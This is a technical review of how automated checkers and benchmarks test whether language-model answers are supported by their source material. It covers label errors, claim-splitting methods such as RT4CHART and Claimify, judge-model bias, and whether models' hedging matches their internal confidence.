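Correcting the mislabelled examples and dropping the ambiguous ones changed the ranking of nine checkers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth, and three larger general-purpose models each rose one place. The researchers conclude that faulty labels had distorted the original ranking, which is likely, but their method could also have produced some of the change. Readers reviewed an example only if a language model had contradicted its label, so every correction moved a label towards some model's verdict. The researchers sensibly left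 the four selecting models out of the ranking, but two of those come from the same company as o1, which moved up. They also showed readers the model's argument before the readers decided, and encouraged them to consult ChatGPT but warned them not to trust it fully.

These corrections reduced the number of "not supported" labels from 869 to 693 and raised the number of "supported" labels from 872 to 897. So the new readers often found the original labellers too strict, or the case unclear, whereas the new readers of RAGTruth mostly found the original labellers too lenient. The task may explain the difference, since labellers can easily overlook a fault in a long answer or be too strict about a single short statement.

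### Averaging bias

Many benchmarks attach one human label to a whole summary. In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested whether such labels follow the strict rule, using four benchmarks with average text lengths of two to eight sentences. The benchmarks had no usable labels for single sentences, so the researchers used five openly available judge models to label them. For each text, they took both the minimum (the strict rule) and the mean of each judge's verdicts, and measured how strongly each result correlated with the human label. If the mean correlates at least as well as the minimum, they conclude that the labellers did not apply the strict rule.

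This conclusion requires a fairly accurate judge, because wrong flags affect the minimum much more than the mean. For example, a labeller might apply the strict rule perfectly to four-sentence summaries in which each sentence independently has an 80% chance of being supported. If the judge is wrong about 5% of sentences, the correlation with the label is 0.81 for the minimum and 0.71 for the mean. If the judge is wrong about 20%, the correlations are 0.40 and 0.43, and the test result would wrongly suggest that the labeller averages.

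Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many errors the test can tolerate. The limit is 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN, which consists of news summaries, and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, which consists mostly of answers to questions. For DiverSumm, a set of mainly longer summaries, and *HaluEval* (2023), the test tolerates any rate below 50%. They then labelled 492 sentences themselves and estimated that the judges erred on 10 to 29% of sentences, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Every estimate is below its limit. They write that the 95% intervals are too, but by their own figures the intervals extend above the limit for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other. The calculation also assumes that a judge errs equally often in both directions, but the judges were instructed to mark a sentence as unfaithful when in doubt.

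The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, by up to 0.11 and 0.12 respectively. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the mean did better for three of the five judges, and most of the differences were small.

The uniform results are the least informative about human labellers. No annotator judged the summaries in *HaluEval*, so there were no labels to average. The benchmark counts the published reference summary of each news article as faithful and pairs it with a false one that ChatGPT wrote and selected for plausibility. When Rashkin and colleagues' raters judged 200 reference summaries from the same news collection, they found only 54% of the understandable ones fully supported. Many of the benchmark's "faithful" summaries are therefore probably faulty.

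In the 25 AggreFact-Other texts that the researchers labelled by hand, 54% of the sentences were fragments or otherwise unclear, and only 4% of the texts mixed supported and unsupported sentences. By the judges' labels, 47% of the benchmark's texts were mixed. The minimum and mean sentence scores can disagree only on mixed texts. For two of the judges, the human label correlated even better with the highest sentence score than with the mean. People are unlikely to accept an answer because one sentence in it is right, so judge errors on fragments seem a better explanation than people averaging over sentences.

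The mixed results do not rule out averaging by the labellers either. In a simulation with a perfect judge, the two correlations differed by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN when 60% of the labels came from averaging, and not at all on DiverSumm when 40% did. But for several of the datasets in AggreFact-CNN, annotators had marked errors by sentence or span, and the benchmark's makers then applied the strict rule. If a faulty summary in those datasets has a positive label, someone probably overlooked the fault.

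The manual review is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that had a positive label but contained at least one sentence flagged by all five judges. These made up 2% of the positive summaries on AggreFact-CNN, 7% on DiverSumm, 14% on HaluEval and 40% on AggreFact-Other. The researchers reviewed up to 25 from each benchmark and confirmed that 61 of the 78 unanimously flagged sentences were unsupported. Some are plain errors, such as a summary that puts Barcelona six points clear when the article says the manager is six games from the title. Others are leftover web text, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", which a labeller could reasonably have ignored.

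The same pattern appears within single sentences. In two datasets where people had labelled each sentence separately, a language model split each sentence into about five claims, and the mean claim score beat the minimum in all ten comparisons. Here the labels do come from people, but the judges were less reliable. Of 20 reviewed sentences that people had accepted and all five judges had faulted, only nine contained a real error. One of the nine says that a resolution passed with unanimous support, while the source says only that "the ayes have it".

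Some answers with positive labels have faults that the strict rule would catch. The evidence that labellers average rather than overlook faults is much weaker, because labels record only their verdicts, not how they reached them.

### What agreement with labellers measures

An unmarked fault affects a checker's score in much the same way whether the labellers overlooked it or forgave it. Suppose 42 of 100 answers are faulty and the labellers mark only 25 of them, the ratio Yu and colleagues found in RAGTruth. Against those labels, a checker that flags exactly the 42 faulty answers has a precision of 25/42, or 0.60, and an F1 of 0.75. A checker that repeats the labellers' verdicts gets 1.00 on every measure, although it misses 17 faulty answers. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that a checker can rank first by being as tolerant as the labellers, so agreement with them does not measure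 strictness. They add that models trained on such labels may learn the same tolerance.

Human labels can show how people following a given set of instructions read an answer. In clear cases, these readings are probably about as close to the truth as we can get, and a checker has a weakness if it misses faults that several readers independently agree on. Labels are weaker evidence that an answer has no faults when readers marked none. They also cannot reliably separate checkers with similar scores. MiniCheck led o1 by 0.7 points before Seo and colleagues corrected the labels, and trailed it by 4.2 points afterwards.

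To get labels that follow the strict rule, an auditor can ask people for a verdict on each claim, combine the verdicts by calculation, and keep ambiguous claims in a separate category. This is slow. The hard examples took four minutes per claim, and at that rate one reader would need 80 minutes for an answer with 20 claims.

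## Tests of automated checkers of evidence support

At four minutes per claim, people can label enough answers to test a checker, but not enough to audit everything a busy system writes. Most automated checkers of long answers divide the work in a way that *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) traces to FActScore (Min et al., 2023). FActScore splits a biography written by a language model into short factual statements, checks each one against Wikipedia and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) adds a step that rewrites each statement so that it makes sense by itself, and searches Google for evidence.

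Both systems test whether statements are true according to outside sources. A support checker can follow the same steps using only the supplied material as evidence.

### The five steps

1. Split the answer into claims. A language model usually does this, one sentence at a time.
2. Restore missing context, for example by replacing "it" with the thing it refers to.
3. Find the evidence. A checker can read a short document whole but may have to search a long one.
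4. Judge each claim against that evidence.
5. Combine the verdicts, as an average or under the strict rule.

For the library answer, the first four steps should give this result:

| Sentence in the answer | Claim with context restored | Evidence in the notice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading room opens at 9:00 on weekdays. | Unchanged | Open Monday to Friday from 9:00 | Supported |
| Visitors may borrow up to six items. | Visitors to the library may borrow up to six items. | The limit is four | Contradicted |
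| Parking is free. | Parking at the library is free. | None | Without evidence |
| Visitors certainly want evening opening. | Visitors certainly want the reading room to open in the evening. | A survey of 40 visitors "suggests" it "might be popular" | Without evidence |
| It closes at 5 pm. (twice) | The reading room closes at 5 pm. | Open until 17:00 | Supported |

With the duplicate counted once, two of the five claims have support, which is the average of 0.40 calculated earlier.

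Each step can go wrong. "It closes at 5 pm" follows sentences about parking and evening opening, so a model that restores context carelessly might write "The car park closes at 5 pm", which the notice does not support. If the splitting step shortens the fourth claim to "Visitors want evening opening", a lenient judge might accept it because of the survey. A checker that splits more finely could get three claims from the first sentence: that there is a reading room, that it opens at 9:00 and that it opens on weekdays. All three are supported, so the average rises to 4/7, or 0.57, although the answer has not changed.

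### How splitting changes the score

It is not obvious when to stop splitting an answer into smaller claims. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could stay as one claim or become three, about the medal, the event and the year.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, used GPT-4o to apply four methods for splitting answers into claims to 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. VeriScore, which extracts only statements that evidence could confirm or refute, produced the fewest claims, 7,420. SAFE produced 22,786. DnD, a prompt that Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) designed in *DNDSCORE* to split sentences and restore context at the same time, produced the most, 27,717.

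Splitting a sentence into more claims creates more chances for a false alarm. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares splitting methods on single sentences from the search assistant Perplexity. A sentence passed only if all its claims passed. FActScore's prompt produced nearly 11 claims per sentence and VeriScore's about 2.5. The F1, averaged over supported and unsupported sentences, was 0.66 for FActScore's prompt and 0.72 for VeriScore's. False alarms under the strict rule could explain the difference. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of supported claims, with independent errors, it would reject 43% of supported sentences split into 11 claims, but only 10 to 14% of those split into two or three. Some of the extra claims are also useless, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

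Splitting an answer into too few claims can hide faults. DyDecomp, a method for splitting answers, produced fewer than two claims per answer on average. On long Copilot answers, the checker that used it passed 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. That checker also used a different judge from the other methods, so the coarse splitting may not be the only cause of the low catch rate.

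None of the methods worked well on those long answers. The splitting model that Magomere and colleagues trained caught half of the unsupported answers, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported answers) was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. On single sentences, the same model reached 80 to 82%. The judge did not necessarily cause the drop, because the long answers also required evidence from Google and the researchers combined the verdicts with a kind of average instead of the strict rule.

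### When a claim loses its context

Splitting an answer into claims can change a claim's meaning even if its words are copied accurately. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, an answer reports that John Smith supported government regulations during a podcast episode on electric vehicles. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and reject the claim, although that evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence.

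To measure how often this matters, they had a model add as much context as possible to each claim, searched separately for evidence on the short and long versions, and compared the verdicts. The verdict changed for 11.5 to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitting method and the search engine. The rate would probably be lower in an audit against fixed supplied material, because some of the changes must come from the two searches finding different pages.

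Their own method, Claimify, adds two stages before splitting. In the selection stage, a model drops sentences with nothing to verify and removes opinions from sentences that also contain verifiable content. In the disambiguation stage, it looks for words or grammar with more than one possible reading and assesses whether a group of readers would probably agree on one, given the context. If not, Claimify extracts no claims from the sentence. It usually puts any context it adds in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so an auditor can see which words the model inferred.

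About 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the original sentence and its context, compared with 89% for DnD. Claimify also captured 88% of the verifiable details in the sentences. VeriScore's claims followed from the source just as often but captured only 56% of the details. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because a checker cannot flag a fault in a detail it never extracted. SAFE captured 87% of the details and DnD 92%, but both also turned most of the unverifiable details into claims.

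GPT-4o both extracted and scored the claims in these tests, which could favour some methods. As a check, the researchers labelled 80 claims themselves and disagreed with GPT-4o on faithfulness in only five cases. Claimify's cautious approach also has a drawback for auditors, because it discards the whole of an ambiguous sentence, including any clear statements in it. An audit should report such sentences separately, because otherwise an answer could pass by being too vague to check.

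Restoring context adds information to a claim, which can introduce a different error. Gunjal and Durrett give the example "The album was released in 2018", which becomes a claim about "the 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album". If the evidence includes the year but not the fact that the album is a compilation, the checker may reject the whole claim, and the auditor will look for a mistake in the date.

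The researchers tested this with evidence that a language model wrote to support every fact in an answer except one. Rewriting the claims with a simple prompt changed 13.4% of them from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% for SAFE's more restrictive prompt. The researchers read these cases and judged that the rewriting had added too much in 72.5% of them for the simple prompt and 43.8% for SAFE's, or about 10% and 2% of all claims. Because the evidence was designed to expose the problem, it would probably occur less often with ordinary documents.

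Wanner and colleagues try to avoid both errors by giving the judge both the short claim and the rewritten one, and asking it to verify only the short claim. In one case, the short claim about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera was "He began his wrestling career", and the rewriting step added another wrestler's real name. A judge that saw only the rewritten claim rejected it, while a judge that saw both versions accepted the short claim.

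The scores depended heavily on the method. For one set of biographies by 12 language models, the average share of supported claims was 33.0% with plain FActScore, 46.0% when the checker rewrote the claims after splitting, and 61.5% with one version of the new method. The study did not compare these scores with human verdicts, so it does not establish which is right. Almost all the changed verdicts went from unsupported to supported. Many of these changes were probably correct, because a judge cannot verify a statement about an unnamed "she". But the judge's prompt includes the instruction to answer "based on the given reference document and context", and the context comes from the answer under audit, so a judge could treat the answer's own words as evidence.

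Liu and colleagues' system stores a claim's context separately, as labelled qualifiers. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" is a core statement, and the year and the exclusion of overseas departments are its qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the judge can flag just the year. On 157 biographies with human labels, the system's scores differed from the human scores by about 0.08 on average, compared with 0.09 for VeriScore. Part of this small gain came from counting repeated facts only once.

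### RT4CHART step by step

Yu and colleagues, who relabelled RAGTruth, also built a checker called RT4CHART that uses only the supplied material as evidence. First, a language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims. The model is not given the source, because that might influence how it words the claims, and it is instructed to keep negations, quantities, dates and hedges. Each claim stays linked to its sentence so that the checker can later mark where the fault is.

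RT4CHART then cuts the source into chunks of 25 sentences, each sharing ten sentences with the next. The overlap makes it less likely that a cut will separate two sentences that together support a claim. A judge model compares every claim with every chunk, and a fixed rule merges the results into a provisional verdict:

- If any chunk contradicts the claim, the claim is contradicted.
- If no chunk contradicts it and at least one supports it, the claim is supported.
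- If no chunk does either, the claim is without evidence.

Next, the judge reads the whole source for each claim. If the provisional verdict was "supported" or "contradicted", the prompt identifies the chunk that verdict was based on. If it was "without evidence", the judge searches the source without a hint. In both cases, the judge must extract the evidence again and may change the verdict.

Yu and colleagues illustrate why this second reading is needed with a four-sentence policy on free trials, split into two-sentence chunks. One claim in the answer is that verified new users can get one seven-day trial extension. The first sentence of the policy limits extensions to the free-trial plan, the second limits eligibility to new users who verify their identity, and the fourth allows eligible users one seven-day extension. No chunk contains all three sentences, so the provisional verdict is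 that the claim is without evidence. On the second reading, the judge combines the three sentences and changes the verdict to supported.

Finally, RT4CHART applies the strict rule. It labels an answer "contradicted" if any claim is contradicted, "without evidence" if none is contradicted but at least one lacks evidence, and "supported" only if every claim is supported. It would label the library answer "contradicted" because of the six items.

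### What RT4CHART gains

The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, as the judge. On RAGTruth++, the 408 examples that Blue Guardrails had relabelled, RT4CHART reached a precision of 0.845, a recall of 0.718 and an F1 of 0.776. The best outside system, HHEM, a scorer from the company Vectara, reached an F1 of 0.424. Yu and colleagues describe the difference in F1 as an 83% improvement.

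Most of that improvement came from using GPT-4o mini, which reached an F1 of 0.727 when given the whole source and answer in a single prompt. Splitting the answer, searching the chunks and reading the source again added only 0.049. That gain is larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs (0.014), but it is modest given the many extra model calls.

RT4CHART was much better than the single prompt at locating the fault, with a span F1 of 0.404 compared with 0.081. Span F1 measures how closely the text a checker marks overlaps with the text people marked. An auditor who has to correct or investigate an answer may care more about this difference than the overall verdict. Even so, only half of the text RT4CHART marked was faulty, and it marked only a third of the faulty text. The researchers think it loses precision because it often marks a whole sentence when only a few words are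 wrong.

The second reading raised F1 on RAGTruth++ from 0.740 to 0.776, so without it RT4CHART would have been barely better than the single prompt. On the 2,675 answers that Yu and colleagues relabelled themselves, it left F1 unchanged at 0.845. Recall rose and precision fell on both datasets because the second reading added flags. It must mainly have overturned provisional verdicts of "supported", perhaps because a passage that seems to support a claim looks different in the full document. Yu and colleagues suggest that the second reading helps when supporting evidence is scattered across chunks, as in the free-trial example, but finding such evidence would remove flags.

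Reducing the chunk size from 25 sentences to 15 lowered F1 on the larger dataset from 0.84 to between 0.74 and 0.78, mostly because precision dropped. The merging rule may explain this, since a single mistaken contradiction overrides any number of supporting chunks, and smaller chunks give the judge more chances to make that mistake.

Changing the judge had a larger effect. The researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger open-weight model, and left everything else the same:

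| Measure | RAGTruth++, GPT-4o mini | RAGTruth++, GLM-4.7 | All 2,675 answers, GPT-4o mini | All 2,675 answers, GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.845 | 0.808 | 0.781 | 0.663 |
| Recall | 0.718 | 0.983 | 0.920 | 0.992 |
| F1 | 0.776 | 0.887 | 0.845 | 0.795 |

F1 rises by 0.11 on one dataset and falls by 0.05 on the other, so it is hard to accept Yu and colleagues' description of the performance as "broadly stable". GLM-4.7 found nearly every labelled fault, but a third of its flags on the larger dataset were wrong according to that dataset's labels. Some of those flags may be correct, because people reviewed only the answers on which an earlier model had disagreed with the original label. On RAGTruth++, where two annotators read every example, fewer than a fifth of GLM-4.7's flags counted as wrong. The larger dataset also includes a different kind of task, writing text from structured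 data, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Either way, an auditor who changes the judge should measure its error rates again.

The researchers report that RT4CHART makes two recurring mistakes. It sometimes flags sound answers when the source repeats or contradicts itself, and it treats a hedged statement and a firm one as equivalent if they are about the same thing. It might therefore pass "Visitors certainly want evening opening", even though the splitting step keeps the word "certainly".

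### When one prompt does better

Splitting short statements into parts can make a good judge perform worse. Liu and colleagues used ClearFacts, the corrected benchmark from Seo and colleagues, which pairs each statement with its evidence. They gave the same large open-weight models either the whole statement or its parts. Qwen3.5-397B had an F1 of 0.862 on whole statements and 0.811 to 0.859 with three splitting methods. A smaller model from the same family had 0.876 on whole statements and 0.815 to 0.835 with splitting.

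Most of the loss came from the splitting methods rejecting supported statements, since one wrong verdict on a part is enough to reject the whole statement. The researchers read 50 of their own system's errors and found that the main causes were over-strict verdicts and faulty or ambiguous labels in the benchmark. This setting favours direct judging because the statements are short and nobody has to search for evidence. A model that judges a 20-claim answer in a single prompt has more to overlook, and an auditor would still want to know which claim failed.

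### Other kinds of checker

HHEM takes a source and a whole answer, and returns one score for how consistent they are. In the RT4CHART tests, every answer it flagged on RAGTruth++ was faulty, but it found only 27% of the faulty answers. On the larger dataset, it found 61% of the faulty answers, and 89.4% of the answers it flagged were faulty. The tests used Vectara's recommended threshold of 0.5. An auditor could raise the threshold to catch more faults, with more false alarms, so these figures don't show the best HHEM can do.

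Vectara also publishes a leaderboard that ranks language models by how often HHEM flags their summaries. If HHEM misses a similar share of faults in these summaries, the published rates are too low, and a model whose faults are hard to detect will rank too high.

LettuceDetect is a small model trained to mark unsupported stretches of text. Its strengths are the opposite of RT4CHART's. On RAGTruth++, 91% of the text it marked was faulty, but it marked only 13.5% of the faulty text. It suits an auditor who wants a short list of likely faults, but an answer with no marks may still contain many faults.

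MiniCheck, another small trained model, reads a passage and a single claim and estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim. Another model must first split the answer into claims, and accuracy depends on which two models are paired. Magomere and colleagues trained their splitting model with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. When they replaced MiniCheck with a similar verifier, balanced accuracy on the Perplexity sentences fell from 80% to 73%.

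SelfCheckGPT and MetaQA look for disagreement among alternative answers. Yu and colleagues adapted them to use the source, but both systems still scored lower than HHEM and LettuceDetect.

| Checker | Output | F1 on RAGTruth++ | F1 on all 2,675 answers | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | One score | 0.424 | 0.724 | One call |
| LettuceDetect | Marked text | 0.371 | 0.681 | A small model reads the source and answer |
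| MiniCheck | A probability for each claim | Not tested | Not tested | Splitting, then a small model for each claim |
| GPT-4o mini, single prompt | Verdict and marked text | 0.727 | Not tested | One call |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | Verdict, marked text and evidence for each claim | 0.776 | 0.845 | Many calls, about one US cent in total |

RT4CHART cost $27.93 to run on the 2,675 answers. Frontier models cost more per call, which can limit their use. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people but was too expensive to use on all of the study's more than 100,000 sentences. An auditor can reduce the cost by running a cheap checker first and sending doubtful answers to a stronger one, but faults that the first checker misses will never reach the stronger one.

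### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses judge models to compare the models that write answers. Each test gives a model a document and a request, and the model must write a long response based only on the document. In the original version (Google DeepMind, 2024), the judges first disqualified responses that didn't fulfil the request. Without that stage, a model could have scored well by saying very little. The remaining responses then had to pass the strict rule. The final score was the average across three judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Averaging reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, such as giving higher scores to models from its own company.

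*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 2 has improved judge models. The score is the average accuracy on a public and a private set of prompts. The private prompts make it harder for developers to tune their models to the benchmark. Kaggle, a data-science platform, runs the tests.

In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) followed, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5.

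The final score doesn't show whether a response failed because it neglected the request or because it contained an unsupported claim. Like any score under the strict rule, it also falls as responses get longer. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being supported, 82% of responses with 10 claims would pass, but only 55% of those with 30. The published margins of error, about two points for most models, do not appear to include the judges' errors.

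### Agreement with people and the effect of prior belief

A judge model might approve a statement because it matches what the model learned in training, without comparing it with the source. A September 2026 study by Kochelka and colleagues gives some evidence on this, although it is mainly about the models that write the text.

The researchers took facts of local interest from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia and wrote them as short data entries. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real names, places and dates, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones. Nine open-weight models then turned the entries into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. Judges scored each output from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the entry, regardless of whether the entry was true.

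The researchers also labelled 540 outputs by hand while they refined the judges' prompt, and another 108 afterwards. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Kappa on the 540 | Kappa on the 108 | Exact agreement on the 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
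| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

The second set has only 108 outputs, so the differences among the first four are too small to rank them. DeepSeek is clearly worse, even though the researchers had refined the prompt using its scores. Only one person labeled each output, so the study cannot show how closely two people would have agreed. The scale also penalized text in the wrong language, which is unrelated to support, and many of the largest disagreements between Kimi and DeepSeek involved such text.

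If judges give higher scores to claims that match their prior knowledge, sentences about false entries should score lower than equally faithful sentences about true ones. On average, Kimi scored the sentences about false entries 0.05 points lower than those about true ones, and DeepSeek scored the same sentences 0.18 points lower. The writing models may have made more mistakes on false entries, but that cannot explain why the two judges differ.

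Comparison with the human labels shows that Kimi was biased too. It gave higher scores than people did, by 0.35 points on true entries, 0.25 on fictional ones and 0.16 on counterfactual ones. Relative to people, it therefore favoured true entries over counterfactual ones by about 0.19 points, nearly four times the gap of 0.05 in its own scores.

Kimi's beliefs do not seem to be the reason. When asked to classify the sentences, it called 44% of the true ones counterfactual. It scored sentences it took to be true about 0.05 points higher than people did, and those it took to be counterfactual 0.28 points higher. If the objection were right, the larger gap would be on the sentences it took to be true. Swapping names and dates can produce strange sentences, which people and model judges may handle differently for reasons unrelated to belief.

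Telling the judges which entries were true, fictional or counterfactual did not help. DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.15 points and its kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.50. Kimi's scores changed no more than they might have on a rerun.

Judges' beliefs could still affect their scores without showing up in these averages, because a judge that relies on memory can make two mistakes with opposite effects. It can mark down a faithful sentence because the source is wrong, which lowers the scores for false entries, or it can accept a sentence that corrects the source without saying so, which raises them. One writing model made such a correction when it dated the Battle of White Mountain to 1620, the correct year, although the entry said 2013. Counting how often judges accept such corrections would measure the second mistake directly.

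That second mistake is most likely in an audit of support when the supplied material differs from common knowledge. People make it too. In one RAGTruth example from Yu and colleagues, a plaintiff is "Joe Doe" in the source but "John Doe" in the answer, and the original annotators did not mark the change.

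## Experiments on whether stated confidence is warranted

A support checker can miss a single wrong word, such as "certainly" where the source has "might". Researchers have used three standards to judge such wording: how often statements with that wording are true, how confident the model is internally, and how strong the supplied evidence is.

| Stated confidence compared with | What a mismatch means | What the auditor needs |
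|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Statements worded this way are true less often, or more often, than the wording implies | Many answers and an outside source of truth |
| Internal confidence | The wording is firmer or weaker than the model's own probabilities or repeated answers justify | Token probabilities, or new runs of the same model |
| Strength of the evidence | The wording is firmer or weaker than the supplied material justifies | The supplied material |

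An auditor who has only a single finished record can check stated confidence only by comparing it with the evidence. The record may include token probabilities, but these are a poor guide when the model writes freely. Asking the same question many times requires new runs, and measuring accuracy requires many answers.

The three comparisons can give different results for the same sentence. Suppose a model is given a library's notice that doesn't mention parking. It writes "Parking is certainly free", repeats this in 20 further runs, and is right. The wording matches the model's internal confidence and is consistent with the facts, but the notice doesn't warrant "certainly", or even "probably".

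### Turning words into numbers

Most of these experiments need a number for how confident a sentence sounds. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) use decisiveness, which they define as the probability a reader would give to a statement, judging only by the answer's wording. "Barack Obama is an American politician" scores close to 1, and "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" scores much lower. A judge model estimates the score. To test the judge, the researchers inserted hedges such as "highly likely" into 100 answers. Its scores generally agreed with the probabilities that people had given those hedges in a survey.

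A single rating of how confident an answer sounds hides disagreement among readers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) recorded a range in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. GPT-5 mini wrote correct answers to factual questions in seven languages, expressing varying degrees of confidence. Ten speakers of each language read 80 of these answers and gave a lower and an upper limit for how likely the model seemed to think it was right. The limits averaged 39% and 61% in English, and 39% and 68% in Hindi.

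For each expression, the researchers fitted a Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and a larger sum α + β means the readings cluster more tightly. For example, Beta(6, 4) and Beta(60, 40) both have a mean of 0.60, but their standard deviations are 0.15 and 0.05. Readers could easily take an expression with the first distribution to mean 45% or 75%, while nearly all readings of an expression with the second would be within 10 points of 60%.

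Italian and Hindi readers gave higher values to the least certain expressions than readers of the other languages did, and Japanese readers gave lower values to the most certain ones. These differences may not all come from the readers. GPT-5 mini produced different expressions in each language, so the Italian ones may have been stronger, and each language's average depends on only seven to ten people. The researchers also excluded anyone who put the lower limit for a high-certainty phrase below 40%, or the upper limit for a low-certainty phrase above 60%, which removed three of the ten Hindi readers. This rule removes careless readers, but it could also remove people who read the phrases differently.

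To score new answers, Terranova and colleagues look up the most similar rated expressions and average their distributions. The resulting estimates differed from the readers' mean rating by 0.075 on average, compared with 0.183 for a language model they had trained for the task. Even an accurate table of hedges may understate an answer's effect on readers. Terranova and colleagues cite *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) for the warning that users may overestimate a model's confidence even when it hedges.

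### Wording and internal confidence

Yona and colleagues measure internal confidence by asking the same question 20 more times and counting how many of the new answers contradict the statement. If five do, internal confidence is 0.75. For an answer of L sentences, each with one statement, their measure of agreement is

F = 1 − (1/L) Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

Suppose an answer reads: "Parking is free. I think the reading room closes at 5 pm." The sentence about parking has a decisiveness of 0.95, but nine of the 20 repeated answers contradict it, so internal confidence is 0.55. The sentence about closing time has a decisiveness of only 0.60, but none of the repeated answers contradicts it, so internal confidence is 1.00. Both gaps are 0.40, and F is 0.60. Average decisiveness and average internal confidence are both 0.775, so comparing the averages would show no gap.

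F does not depend on whether an answer is true, so a model that gives the same false answer in every run without hedging gets a perfect score. In longer answers, a sentence counts as undisputed if the repeated answers don't mention its subject. An invented detail that appears in only one run could therefore get an internal confidence of 1.

Averaging F over many answers makes comparisons between models unfair. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1 and F equals its internal confidence. On easy questions, where internal confidence might average 0.9, that model would score 0.9. The conditional version sorts the answers into ten bins by internal confidence, averages F within each bin, and gives every bin equal weight. A model that never hedges then gets about 0.95 in the top bin, 0.05 in the bottom one and 0.5 overall. Researchers therefore treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose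 wording is unrelated to its internal confidence.

This baseline is too low, because other ways of ignoring internal confidence score higher. Yona and colleagues state that a random level of decisiveness also gives 0.5. That is true if the model randomly picks either 0 or 1, but if it picks uniformly from the range between them, the average gap is one third and the score is 0.67. A model that added "there is an even chance that" to every sentence, for a constant decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75.

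These figures make the published scores less impressive. In 2024, models without special instructions scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best model, Gemini Ultra, to 0.70 on one set of questions. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports scores near or below 0.5 without such an instruction, and gains of up to 0.2 with one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. A model could reach any score in that range by hedging every sentence equally. The correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence is better evidence, and both Yona and colleagues and *MetaFaith* found it weak.

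### Whether models use hedges consistently

A model could still use hedges consistently in its own way, such as by writing "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence is about 0.9. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences that contained it. They treated sentences without a hedge as another category. They then measured how well these averages predicted the model's internal confidence in new sentences.

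On new questions from the same set, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On other sets it was between 0.12 and 0.29, and GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. An auditor who worked out what "probably" means for a model on history questions could not safely use the result on medical ones. Difficulty seems to be part of the reason, because for most models the same hedge went with clearly higher internal confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate.

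The ranking of the hedges looks more stable, with an average correlation between question sets of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But much of this stability came from sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. So for most of the models with published figures, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains.

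Average internal confidence also varied little between hedges, with the averages having a standard deviation of 8 to 29% of their mean. Liu and Cohan conclude that models struggle to distinguish hedges by internal confidence, but a model that was nearly always confident would show the same pattern. They reply that internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a task. However, a range depends only on the two most extreme sentences. The two Gemini 3 models, which had the smallest spread, may have had few uncertain sentences to hedge.

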